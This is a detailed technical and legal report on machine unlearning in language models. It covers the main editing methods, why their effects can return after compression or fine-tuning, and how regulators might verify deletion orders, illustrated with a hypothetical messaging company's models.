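The usual methods for language models don't guarantee that the data's influence is removed. Most continue training the model with a different objective. In the formulas below, π(y|x) is the probability that the model produces text y after prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability before unlearning, and E_F is an average over the forget set.

Ordinary training raises the probability of the training text. Gradient ascent does the reverse to the forget set, by minimising:

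L = E_F[log π(y|x)]

This objective has no lower bound, because the logarithm of a probability can fall indefinitely. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, call the resulting failure "catastrophic collapse". In their tests, the model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish. Text that the model has already forgotten keeps changing the weights as much as before, so the damage continues.

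Their alternative, negative preference optimisation (NPO), weakens the push as the text becomes less likely:

L = (2/β) · E_F[log(1 + (π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))^β)]

The setting β controls how fast the push fades. At the start of the edit, the ratio is 1 and the push is the same as in gradient ascent. If β is 1, the push falls to 18% of its starting strength once the text is a tenth as likely as it was, and to 2% once it is a hundredth as likely. Zhang and colleagues proved, for a simplified model, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. The model can still collapse if engineers run NPO for long enough.

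Engineers can also train the model to prefer a substitute answer ỹ, such as "I don't know", over the true one. They can do this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that developers normally use to teach models which of two answers people like better:

L = −(1/β) · E_F[log σ(β log(π(ỹ|x)/π₀(ỹ|x)) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)))]

One method trains the model to replace the true answer with a substitute such as "I don't know", using a loss that falls as the substitute becomes more probable relative to the true answer. This training damages the model's honesty about its own knowledge more than its fluency. A model retrained without the data would often guess, sometimes correctly, where the edited model says it doesn't know. If a chatbot answers questions about everyone except one person, people may also conclude that this person asked to be removed.

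Other methods work on the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token before making a prediction. Representation misdirection (RMU) trains the model to scramble these numbers when it processes text like the forget set and to leave them unchanged otherwise. The model then gives confused answers about the subject, but it is not equivalent to a model that was never trained on it.

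Developers usually add a term to each objective that rewards good predictions on the retain set or a sample of it. This limits the damage but makes the result depend on which sample they chose.

### Why the same edit gives different results

Editing methods that use only the forget set cannot always match retraining, because they ignore the order in which the model learned. For example, the toy model whose weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each number ends at 4.5 if it sees 2 and then 8, but at 3 if it sees 8 and then 2. Reversing one halfway step to remove the 8 gives 1 in the first case and −2 in the second. Training on the 2 alone gives 1, so the edit matches retraining only when the model saw the 8 last.

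Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, proved a similar result for simple linear models trained in two stages. Under gradient ascent, the predictions of two models that learned the same data in opposite orders move apart exponentially, so they cannot both match the retrained model. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion weights on four datasets in different orders, and made each model forget the same dataset. The loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems differed by more than 20% between orders.

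Data from the last training stage was usually the hardest to remove. In the smallest Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the log probability of the targeted answers by 7.9 when the model had learned them first and by 0.18 when it had learned them last. A company that trains on disputed data last to reduce the cost of partial retraining may therefore find that data harder to remove without retraining. The proof doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set. Nobody has run this experiment on data mixed into the main training run, which is how Model A learned the messages.

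### What the edits damage

*What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent measurement of the damage, and it covers songs and books. The study used unlearning to try to stop six models, with 7 to 32 billion weights, from reciting 50 works each. It divided each work into passages and counted a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the exact next 100. It then counted how many passages stopped being extractable, both in the 50 works and in works not targeted for removal.

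They built the forget sets in two ways. First, they searched a large training corpus for text resembling each work, as a real company would have to. Second, as a stress test, they used the same passages on which they would later test the model. The table gives averages for the three models on which they compared editing methods. SimNPO is a simplified form of NPO, and UNDIAL trains a model on its own predictions after lowering the scores of the unwanted text.

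| Method | Forget set | Requested passages suppressed | Other works' passages suppressed | Change in general ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | Found by search | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 points |
| UNDIAL | Found by search | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 points |
| RMU | Found by search | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 points |
| SimNPO | Test passages | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 points |
| UNDIAL | Test passages | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 points |
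| RMU | Test passages | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 points |

No combination was selective. Across all six models, SimNPO with the test passages suppressed 99.4% of what the researchers asked it to suppress and 86.3% of what they did not. UNDIAL shows that an edit can leave general ability almost intact, at least on six standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and reading.

Jha and colleagues suspect that works share too many phrases for an edit to separate them. The lyrics of *Never Gonna Give You Up* appeared in at least 147 documents in one corpus, including a computer program and a restaurant review. The edits may also have made the models less likely to recite anything. A messaging company might welcome that, since it wants no private message repeated, but it would not mean that the objectors' data had been removed.

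*Confess What You Know* (2026) traces many unlearning failures to forget sets that leave out things the model has memorised or include things it never learned. Unlike songs, most private messages appear only once in the training data, so the model probably never learned most of the objectors' 50 million messages.

### Output suppression

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it and blocks anything on a list. Developers can also add hidden instructions to each conversation or stop the model from choosing certain words. These measures are quick and cheap, and the company can reverse them if they block too much. They don't change the weights, so anyone who can run the weights without these measures has the original model. Training a model to refuse certain questions does change the weights, but it doesn't necessarily remove what the model learned.

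A filter also needs information about what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter for Spider-Man pictures has to contain information about Spider-Man, even if the developer has removed every such picture from the training data. A filter for the objectors' messages needs the messages or fingerprints of them, which the company may have promised to delete. Fingerprints catch only exact copies, so a paraphrase would get through.

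Suppressing an output therefore doesn't remove the data behind it. Removing data from the weights also doesn't guarantee what users will see, as Bogen and colleagues' Mickey Mouse example showed. Suppose the company retrains Model A without the messages of an objector called Alice. Someone then types in her age, her address and a few of her habits, and the model infers a likely illness, which she would want kept private, from what it learned about similar people. A user could also paste one of her old messages into the chat, and the model would discuss it as though it had never been removed from the training data.

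### Removing a record and removing a fact

Someone who asks a company to forget "my data" may mean the messages they wrote or the facts about them. Removing the messages may not remove the facts. Suppose Alice wrote that she has diabetes, and a friend replied "don't forget your insulin". If the friend hasn't objected to the use of their own messages, exact removal of Alice's messages leaves the reply in the training data. The retrained model may still link Alice to diabetes, even though the removal has succeeded by the formal definition.

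Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Forgetting Similar Samples*, tested image and language models on datasets that contained many records similar to the ones they removed. Most unlearning methods, as well as retraining from scratch, removed clearly less influence than they should have. They conclude that current methods remove samples without removing the samples' influence. That seems unfair to retraining, since the remaining influence comes from data the developer is allowed to keep. But it is a fair warning that retraining may not erase a fact.

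Removing a fact from a model is harder to define than removing a set of records. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model told to forget that Paris is the capital of France should also stop saying that the Eiffel Tower is in France's capital. Because someone has to choose where the forgetting stops, they argue that removing facts is a policy question and that researchers should call it suppression or editing. They would reserve "unlearning" for attempts to match a model retrained without a precisely defined set of records.

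Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Making LLMs Truly Forget* that even when a model no longer states a fact directly, it can often work it out from related facts it still holds. Their method finds those supporting facts and makes the model forget some of them too, which made the forgetting more thorough while keeping the model useful. This could create a further problem for personal data, because the supporting facts may come from other people who never asked for their data to be removed.

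Skills raise the opposite problem. Yoon and colleagues imagine a model trained without permission on worked mathematical solutions. An edit that stops it from answering those questions would leave its improved reasoning untouched. Similarly, if private conversations taught Model A to write in a more natural tone, an edit that blocks individual messages would leave the company with most of what it gained.

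### What the benchmarks measured

Researchers can judge an edit properly only by comparing the edited model with a retrained one, but retraining a large model is usually too expensive. The TOFU benchmark, released in 2024, avoids this problem by fine-tuning a model on biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Since no earlier training data mentioned these authors, fine-tuning the starting model again without 1%, 5% or 10% of them produces an accurate reference with little compute. The main score, forget quality, compares how strongly the edited and retrained models favour correct answers over wrong ones.

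With early methods, forgetting even 10% of the authors tended to ruin the model. Zhang and colleagues reported that NPO, combined with training on the retain set, was the first method to give reasonable results when forgetting half or more of the authors. This was progress, but the test used a small body of fine-tuning data that the model had only just learned.

MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, uses news articles and books and has six criteria. For privacy, it uses membership inference, a statistical test of whether a record was in the training data, to compare the edited model with a retrained one. For memorisation, it mostly rewards low overlap between the model's answer and the original text. Yoon and colleagues object that lower overlap is not always better, because a retrained model would still get some answers partly right. They also found that several later papers used TOFU without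 its retrained reference and counted any failure to give the right answer as forgetting, a measure on which a filter that refuses every question would do very well.

Tests that try to recover forgotten information have problems too. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model that predates TOFU on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. The model became much better at questions about the others, although facts about one invented person should not help with another. The questions evidently contained patterns that gave the answers away. If an edited model's scores rise after further training, it may have learned such patterns rather than recovered forgotten information.

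Prompts can have the same effect. An earlier study had recovered about 55% of the answers on a biology test by adding an optimised text before each question. Feng and colleagues estimated that this text could carry about 1,500 bits, while the correct answers amounted to only about 1,430, so the text itself might have supplied the answers. When they used a similar text on a model that had never undergone unlearning, its score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%.

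### Information that comes back

There is good evidence that many edits hide information without removing it. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which RMU lowered a model's score on biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. After slight further training on material outside the forget set, the score rose to 62.4%, recovering about 94% of the lost accuracy. Some of that recovery could be test-taking skill, but it is unlikely that all of it was.

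Compression can unintentionally undo an edit. Developers often round a model's weights, a step called quantisation, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. A 4-bit version allows each weight only 16 values. Suppose the allowed values are 0.1 apart and an edit moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33. Both round to 0.3, so the edit disappears. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) describes this effect in a Llama model with 7 billion weights. Methods that protect the model's usefulness make small changes, which 4-bit rounding often erases. The changes made by gradient ascent survived, but only because they were so large that they ruined the model. With the finer 8-bit rounding, results stayed closer to those of the uncompressed model.

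Newer methods hold up better under compression. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) reports that, after 4-bit compression, its own method's scores on the MUSE news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 for knowledge overlap and from 1.1 to 5.8 for word-for-word recall. Neither score rose on the books. *KUDA* (2026) found no consistent return of knowledge with a method that alters the model's internal representations, though it made the model somewhat less useful. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also reports much more durable forgetting from editing only the layers that matter most for it. These are all compression tests, and a method that passes one may still fail after further training.

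Customers routinely compress and fine-tune the models they buy, so a company that edits a model and then distributes the weights can't be sure the edit will last, even if nobody tries to undo it.

Data may also remain outside the model's weights, since many chatbots search documents, keep notes on their users or consult other programs. A survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, concluded that testing the model alone cannot show that data is gone from these outside sources, or that it is still gone after later updates. If the messaging company's chatbot can search the old archive, an objector's message can reappear however well the engineers have edited Model A.

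### The best case for editing

The strongest results come from a method that first predicts how the model would behave after retraining. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, noticed that gradient ascent has no target for how much harder each forgotten record should become to predict. Retraining would make some of these records much harder to predict and others hardly any harder, because similar records remain in the training data. An edit that pushes equally on all of them therefore goes too far with some and not far enough with others.

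Their method, datamodel matching, supplies the missing targets in three steps:

1. Train many models on random subsets of the data, and estimate from them how much each training record affects each prediction.
2. Subtract the estimated effect of the forget set from the original model's predictions, which gives a forecast of the retrained model's predictions.
3. Fine-tune the original model to match this forecast on the forget set and a small part of the retain set.

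On two image classification tasks, the edited models' predictions came close to those of retrained models, and the third step took less than 5% of the computation needed to retrain. Earlier methods often did worse than leaving the model unchanged. Datamodel matching was also less likely to overshoot when the fine-tuning ran longer.

The drawback is the first step, which involved training between 1,000 and 40,000 models. A company has to do this only once and can then handle many requests, so it may make sense for a small classifier. For Model A, even 1,000 full-size training runs would cost $40 billion. Another way of estimating the effects used a thousandth of the computing and still worked, though less well. Future improvements in these estimates would carry over directly to unlearning.

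*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies a related idea to language models. It uses a classifier to score how strongly an answer seems to come from the data to be forgotten, and trains the language model to lower that score. This produced answers closer to those of a model retrained without that data than other methods did. The paper acknowledges that true unlearning would be hard to prove formally and that no standard measure of it exists.

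Another approach trains a new model to imitate the edited one, so that nothing left in the old weights can carry over directly. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), the new model started from random weights and trained on the original pretraining data for as many steps as the original model. This could make an edit last longer, but a company willing to pay for that many steps could instead retrain without the forget set.

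### The objectors' tokens in Model A

Model A is much larger than any network for which researchers have shown certified removal or datamodel matching, which leaves only methods without guarantees. Ten passes over the objectors' 1 billion tokens and an equal amount of other text, included to protect the model's other abilities, would cost about $80,000 at the original training rate, or 0.2% of the price of retraining.

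Running the edit on all 50 million messages would change many predictions that should stay almost the same. Most are messages like "see you at 8", which a retrained model would still predict easily because similar phrases are common in the web text and the other 19 billion tokens of messages. Lowering the probability of these messages would make Model A worse at ordinary conversation without bringing it closer to a retrained model.

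The company should first identify which messages Model A can reproduce. Running the model over all 50 million messages without changing any weights would cost less than one $4,000 training pass. Suppose it can complete 50,000 of them, or 0.1%. The forget set then shrinks to about 1 million tokens, which is small enough for engineers to try several methods and measure the damage from each. They should test the edited model again after compression and after some further training.

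| Option | Effect on the objectors' messages | Main drawback | Largest models in the tests above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified removal | Provable limit on their influence | Noise that would probably ruin Model A | 20,000 weights, or the last layers of a larger image model |
| Datamodel matching | Predictions close to a retrained model's | At least 1,000 training runs beforehand | Small image classifiers |
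| NPO and similar edits | Memorised text becomes less likely | Damage to other text, and possible return | 32 billion weights |
| Output filter | Exact copies no longer reach users | Weights unchanged, paraphrases missed | Any size |

A careful edit and a filter together would greatly reduce the chance that a stranger sees an objector's words, so they are a reasonable stopgap while the company prepares a new model without the messages. They would do almost nothing about the other 99.9% of the messages, which Model A can't recite but which still helped shape its weights.

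The company also has to keep using the messages to carry out the edit, because every editing method above requires the forget set except Koloskova and colleagues' noisy training, which uses only the retain set. An objector may reasonably dislike this, so the company should run the edit once, under restricted access, and then delete its working copies.

If the company made Model B as a small add-on that runs on top of Model A, an edit to A also changes B, and the engineers have to check that B still works. If B has its own full set of weights, they have to test and edit it separately. Model C needs an edit only if tests show that it can reproduce messages.

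## Judging whether a deletion order has been met

The messaging company could respond to an order about its 20 billion tokens of messages in several ways, from deleting files to retraining Model A. Whether a response is enough depends on the order's wording. Regulators have told companies to delete the data, to delete models developed "in whole or in part" with it, to erase personal data wherever they hold it, or to stop a particular use.

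### Which technique satisfies which wording

The table assesses each technique on its own, although a company will usually need to combine several. The last column applies to an order to stop using the messages for AI.

| What the company does | Delete the data | Delete models developed in whole or in part with it | Erase personal data wherever held | Stop the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the files | Yes, if it finds every copy | No, the models remain | Arguable, enough only if the models reveal nothing | Arguable, as the old models still run |
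| Deletes Model A only | No, the files remain | No, Model B remains | No, the files remain | No, Model B still runs |
| Deletes Model A and its derived models | No, the files remain | Yes | No, the files remain | Arguable, as the files could train a new model |
| Retrains without the data and deletes the old models | No, the files remain | Yes | Yes, if it also deletes the files | Yes |
| Retrains only the affected shards | No, the files remain | Arguable, as the old system included the data | Yes, if it also deletes the files | Yes |
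| Edits the model (approximate unlearning) | No, the files remain | No, the model's history is the same | Arguable, depends on what tests can extract | No, most edits use the data again |
| Suppresses outputs | No, the files remain | No, the weights are the same | Arguable on Hamburg's view of models, otherwise no | Arguable, only if the banned use is showing the data to people |

The Everalbum wording, "in whole or in part", concerns how the company made a model. Even if engineers edit Model A until it recites none of the messages, the company still developed it in part with them. Retraining satisfies the order because it produces a different model, but the company must still delete the old one.

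Sharded training is harder to judge. If the company had kept all the messages in one of 20 shards, it could retrain that shard's model without them and keep the other 19, which were not trained on any of them. A regulator might reply that the 20 models were one product, developed partly with the messages. The company has the better argument, because the result is the same as if it had never used the messages, but it should settle the question with the regulator before the deadline.

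Under the European wording, whether a deletion order has been met depends on whether personal data remains in the weights. The European Data Protection Board decides this case by case, whereas Hamburg's data protection authority looks only at the files and the outputs. Most edits to the model would breach an order to stop using the messages, because they train on the messages again.

### Why the strictest order is the easiest to check

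A model is a set of files that staff can delete in an afternoon, so the order with the harshest wording in the table requires the least work from the company's engineers. Someone still has to show that no copy survives, but investigators have long experience of looking for hidden documents, and they can check storage logs and backup contracts and interview staff.

A milder order might let the company keep Model A if it removes the messages' influence. To check that, a regulator has to compare A with a model trained without the messages. No such model exists, and the only dependable way to produce one of this size is the $40 million training run that the company hoped to avoid. Regulators therefore have to choose between a possibly excessive remedy that they can check and a proportionate one that they have to take largely on trust.

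### Sworn statements and training logs

The FTC normally relies on statements sworn under penalty of perjury. Its Everalbum order also required the company to create compliance records for ten years and keep each one for five, and allowed FTC staff to pose as customers or suppliers. The FTC could have used its ordinary subpoena powers against Everalbum, but it wrote stronger tools into its OkCupid order, which required no deletion. That order lets the agency question the companies under oath and demand evidence through the federal courts' discovery rules without asking a judge again.

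A sworn statement of deletion can be false because the signer lies or because the signer doesn't know about every copy. Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data survived elsewhere despite certificates of deletion. An honest officer at the messaging company can swear only to what is in the company's register of models. If an engineer once fine-tuned a copy of Model A for a demonstration and never registered it, the officer's statement will be false, and probably nobody will notice.

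Training logs are better evidence that a company has retrained, since they list the files each run read, but the company writes them itself. According to *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026), checking information from an untrusted source without direct access to what it describes is an open problem. The paper's example is training data from outside suppliers, but a regulator who receives a company's logs is in much the same position. Even a genuine log shows only that a clean run took place, so the regulator also has to compare the final weights in the log with those of the model customers are using.

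### Proofs of retraining

Researchers have tried to make such logs harder to fake. In a proof of retraining, the company records the weights w_t after each training step t, the batch of data d_t that the step used, and the rule g that turned the old weights into the new ones. A verifier then repeats the steps and checks two conditions, where F is the forget set and τ is a small allowance for rounding errors:

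‖w_t − g(w_{t−1}, d_t)‖ ≤ τ

d_t ∩ F = ∅

The verifier must get the same result when repeating each training step, and no batch may contain a record from the forget set. Special hardware or cryptographic methods can reduce τ to zero. Repeating all of Model A's training would cost another $40 million, so a regulator would probably check only a sample of the steps.

Users can also test for deletion by planting records with deliberately wrong labels before training and later asking the company to delete them. If the model still gives the planted answers, the company has not removed the records. This does not help people who wrote ordinary messages years before anyone thought of training on them.

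Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* that a dishonest provider can pass both kinds of check while keeping information from the withdrawn data, because other people's records can have much the same effect on the weights. A regulator could make this harder by requiring the company to delete the withdrawn records before it retrains and by choosing the random seed that decides which records go into which batch.

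There is no standard test for whether a deletion order has been met. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, points out that the same model can pass one test and fail another. A company can therefore run several tests and publish only the ones it passed.

### Testing the edited model

Membership inference tests the model directly, without relying on paperwork. The auditor compares how well the model predicts records from the forget set with how well it predicts records it never saw. Researchers often summarise the result as an AUC, the probability that the test ranks a random record from one group above a random record from the other. A score of 0.5 means the test cannot distinguish the groups, while scores near 0 or 1 mean it separates them well. In many evaluations, a score of 0.5 counts as proof of forgetting.

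Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Deletion You Can Check*, tried this test on models that could not have kept anything from the deleted records. They fine-tuned two language models, with 1 and 1.5 billion weights, on 1,000 records, then repeated the fine-tuning without 200 of them. When the records were scientific abstracts, the retrained models scored about 0.47, close to chance. When the records were book excerpts, they scored 0.122 and 0.257, as if the deleted excerpts had left a strong trace.

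The score of 0.257 was probably caused by the choice of comparison group. The benchmark's "unseen" books were a different kind of book from those in the training set, so the test picked up that difference. When Gulati and Wunder used unseen books from the same source as the training books, the score rose to 0.523. They tried this on only one of the two models, and only after they had noticed the problem. Still, the result shows how an honest company could fail an audit because of a poorly matched comparison group.

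A company can also pass a membership test by ruining its model. Gulati and Wunder tried seven strengths of an edit based on gradient ascent, and four brought the average score close to 0.5. Those four also raised the model's perplexity on text it was supposed to keep, by factors ranging from 13 to 49 million. Gulati and Wunder therefore required each edited model to pass the membership test, change mainly on the forget set and stay useful. The retrained models met all these conditions on the abstracts, but no version of the three editing methods they tried did.

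For a model like A, the signal will probably be much weaker. Gulati and Wunder's models trained on 1,000 records six times each, whereas Model A may have trained on each message once among 10 trillion tokens. Their base models had probably already trained on some of the benchmark texts, and the test scored about 0.46 there, little better than guessing. A clean result can also mislead because an edit may hide data without removing it. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also describes this problem.

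An audit can disprove a guarantee more easily than it can prove one. In *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) repeatedly trained a model with a random half of some candidate batches, ran the removal procedure on that half, and guessed from the result which batches they had used. If the removal works, the guesses should be right about half the time. A higher success rate gives a minimum value for ε, the number that limits how far certified removal may depart from retraining. Methods with a mathematical proof, including one of Koloskova's own, produced low values that were consistent with their claims. Methods without a proof often produced values above 50 or 60. An ε of 50 permits a factor of e^50, about 5 × 10²¹, which is no guarantee. The audit needs many training runs, so it is practical for the image and Shakespeare data they used but not for Model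 A.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a company can offer someone who requested deletion. They measure how much the edit lowers the probability the model assigns to a passage, and check whether the drop is clearly larger for the requested data than for the data the company keeps. Eight of eleven editing methods passed this check, but none of the eight made the model forget thoroughly, kept it useful and hid the deletion all at once.

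The proposed remedy trains a wider gap into the edited model. The original model then drafts the answers, and the system rejects any draft that the audit would flag. This improved most of the scores, but it would not satisfy an order like Everalbum's, because the original model, which was trained on the data to be deleted, stays in service. The gap is also weak evidence of deletion, because the company created it to pass the audit.

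### An audit of Model A

Suppose the messaging company edits Model A to remove the objectors' messages, and a regulator sends an auditor. The auditor picks 1,000 of those messages at random and compares them with 1,000 messages that people sent on the same app just after the company finished collecting its training data. The auditor's test flags any message that A predicts unusually well, with the threshold set to flag about 5% of messages A wasn't trained on.

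| Possible result | Objectors' messages flagged | Unseen messages flagged | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 120 | 50 | 70 | about 12 |
| No clear difference | 55 | 50 | 5 | about 10 |

A difference of 70 is almost six standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Either A still reflects the objectors' messages or the two groups differ in some other way, such as the topics people were discussing that month. To find out, the auditor could train a small model on part of the corpus without any messages and run the same test on it. If that model shows a similar difference, the comparison group is a poor match for the objectors.

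Even a clear difference is weak evidence about any one message. The test would flag about 50 of the 120 messages even if A had never seen any of them, so an objector cannot treat a flag as proof. The problem gets worse when deleted records are rare. Gulati and Wunder calculated that with one deleted record for every 100 others, only 37% to 79% of the flags from their best tests would be correct, even though those tests ranked deleted records above retained ones almost perfectly, with AUCs above 0.99.

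A difference of 5 is well within chance, but the true excess could be as high as about 25 in 1,000, which would be 1.25 million of the objectors' 50 million messages. A random sample is also likely to miss the messages that matter most. Suppose again that the original Model A could complete 50,000 of the objectors' messages, or one in 1,000. The sample would contain one such message on average, and it has a 37% chance (0.999^1000) of containing none. Even before the edit, the auditor would almost certainly have found no difference beyond chance.

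The auditor should instead test the 50,000 messages that the original model could complete, which requires access to that model. The two best detectors in Gulati and Wunder's study also compared the model before and after the change. An order that lets a company edit its model should therefore require the company to deposit an encrypted copy of the original with the regulator until the audit is over.

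For the 50,000 messages, the auditor can use a compression test that Feng and colleagues consider useful. The test looks for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a given text word for word. If a five-token prompt produces an unusual 20-token message, the prompt was too short to supply the message, so the model must have stored at least part of it. The test works badly for messages like "see you at 8", which any model can predict.

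### How often to inspect

Inspections cost money, and companies adapt to them. Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, model this as a game. The company chooses ε, and a higher value means weaker removal but a better-performing model. The regulator chooses a number of inspections, m. If the company fails any of them, it pays a fine and has to redo the removal to a required standard. The probability of catching it is:

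1 − ξ^m · e^(−mε)

Here ξ is a number slightly below one that allows for false alarms. If ξ is 0.99 and ε is 1, one inspection catches the company 64% of the time and three inspections catch it 95% of the time.

If the regulator never inspects, the company does best by ignoring all deletion requests. Raising the fine improves compliance, but by less and less. When fines are high and people withdraw a large share of the data, the regulator can do better by inspecting less as requests increase, because the company removes data less thoroughly and its failures become easier to detect. Lin and colleagues see a parallel in China, which has high fines and reduced its required audits in 2025, but a comparison of two jurisdictions is weak evidence.

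They also conclude that regulators should announce in advance how often they will inspect. But the regulator's payoff in the model includes both the quality of removal and the income from fines, minus the cost of inspections. If money counts for enough in that payoff, announcing the number of inspections leads to fewer inspections and weaker removal, which objectors are unlikely to see as an improvement.

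The model assumes that the company uses certified removal, that separate inspections make independent errors, and that the regulator has the strongest possible test. Nobody has achieved certified removal on an AI model of A's size, and two tests of the same AI model are likely to make the same errors.

The assumption that the test fails 64% of edited models is too generous even in theory. Under the definition of certified removal, a test that wrongly fails 1% of properly retrained models can fail at most about e^ε × 1% of edited ones, which is 2.7% at an ε of 1. The experiments used a model with 7,850 weights that recognises handwritten digits, so the percentages have little bearing on chatbots. The point about incentives does carry over, because a regulator that relies on sworn statements and never inspects has only the threat of perjury to keep the company honest.

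### Whether an edit can be a reasonable measure

A company that doesn't want to retrain a model may argue that a careful edit is a reasonable and proportionate response, even if nobody can prove the edit is complete. European law gives this argument some support, since the EDPB tells authorities to weigh whether a measure is technically and financially feasible. Bogen and colleagues consider it extreme to read the GDPR's right to erasure as requiring a company to delete a whole model because one person asks. They add that how the right applies to models is still unsettled, and urge policymakers to rethink what counts as reasonable best efforts when a company relies on unlearning.

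The company needs only days to stop Model A from reciting an objector's messages, whereas training a new model would take much longer and cost $40 million. Retraining might also make no detectable difference for the great majority of messages, which A never memorised.

The text of the GDPR suggests that the duty to erase data is not limited to reasonable steps. Article 17 requires a company to erase data "without undue delay". It mentions cost and available technology only where a company has made the data public and has to inform others of the request. The drafters limited that duty to reasonable steps but put no such limit on erasure itself.

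Cost is also a weak excuse when a company's own choices made removal expensive. The messaging company could have arranged its training so that removing the data cost $2 million or less. If regulators accept expense as a defence, developers have a reason to mix in disputed data as thoroughly as they can.

The most sensible view is that an edit can be a reasonable interim measure if the company also sets a date for retiring the model. AI companies replace their models regularly, and leaving the messages out of the next one would cost little. One retraining run can also cover everyone who has requested deletion by then, as Bogen and colleagues note. A regulator can also check this arrangement, because anyone with access to the company's servers can see whether Model A is still running in December, whereas nobody can verify that an edit removed the messages' influence. The argument fails under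 an Everalbum-type order, which makes no exception for reasonable efforts.

### What Models A, B and C need

The answers for the invented company differ sharply between an Everalbum-type order, a GDPR erasure request from one objector and a settlement like OkCupid's.

| | Everalbum-type order | GDPR erasure request | Settlement like OkCupid's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Delete within 90 days | Keep if it can't reveal the person's messages, otherwise edit, filter and set a retirement date | Keep |
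| Model B | Delete within 90 days | Test separately and treat like A | Keep |
| Model C | Delete unless the regulator agrees otherwise | Probably keep, after the same test | Keep |
| Evidence | Sworn statement, storage logs | Test results, record of the files deleted | Sworn report on what the company tells users |

Under the Everalbum-type order, the company has to delete every copy of A and B, including backups and the checkpoints it saved during training. It may keep one copy offline if a lawsuit requires it. It doesn't have to retrain, though it will probably want to. A new A trained on the other 9.98 trillion tokens would comply.

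If the outputs used to train Model C contain passages from the messages, the company must delete C too. If they don't, it has a reasonable argument for keeping C. But that reading of the order is disputed, so the officer who swears that the company has deleted every affected model would be taking a personal risk. The company should write to the FTC, explain how it made C and ask whether it can keep it. If it gets no clear answer by the deadline, it should delete C.

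Suppose Alice, one of the 400,000 objectors, lives in the EU and asks the company to erase her data. The company deletes her 125 or so messages from its training files and tests whether A, B or C can complete any of them. If none can, it may keep the models, but it must also keep a record of the tests so it can show that it complied. If A can, the company edits and filters A immediately and sets a date for retiring it. The company must also tell any customer running its own copy of B about the erasure. Hamburg's authority would be satisfied if the files and outputs were free of her data.

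If all 400,000 objectors ask, the company can cheaply run the same test on all their messages. An authority would then have much better grounds for ordering the company to replace A, since a single retraining run would satisfy every request.

Under a settlement like OkCupid's, the company may keep all three models and even the messages, but it must not misrepresent how far it deletes people's data. If it edited Model A and told the objectors that it had removed their messages from the model, it could not support that claim and might breach the court's order. It could safely say that it had deleted the messages from its training files, if it had, and that it had made the model less likely to repeat them.
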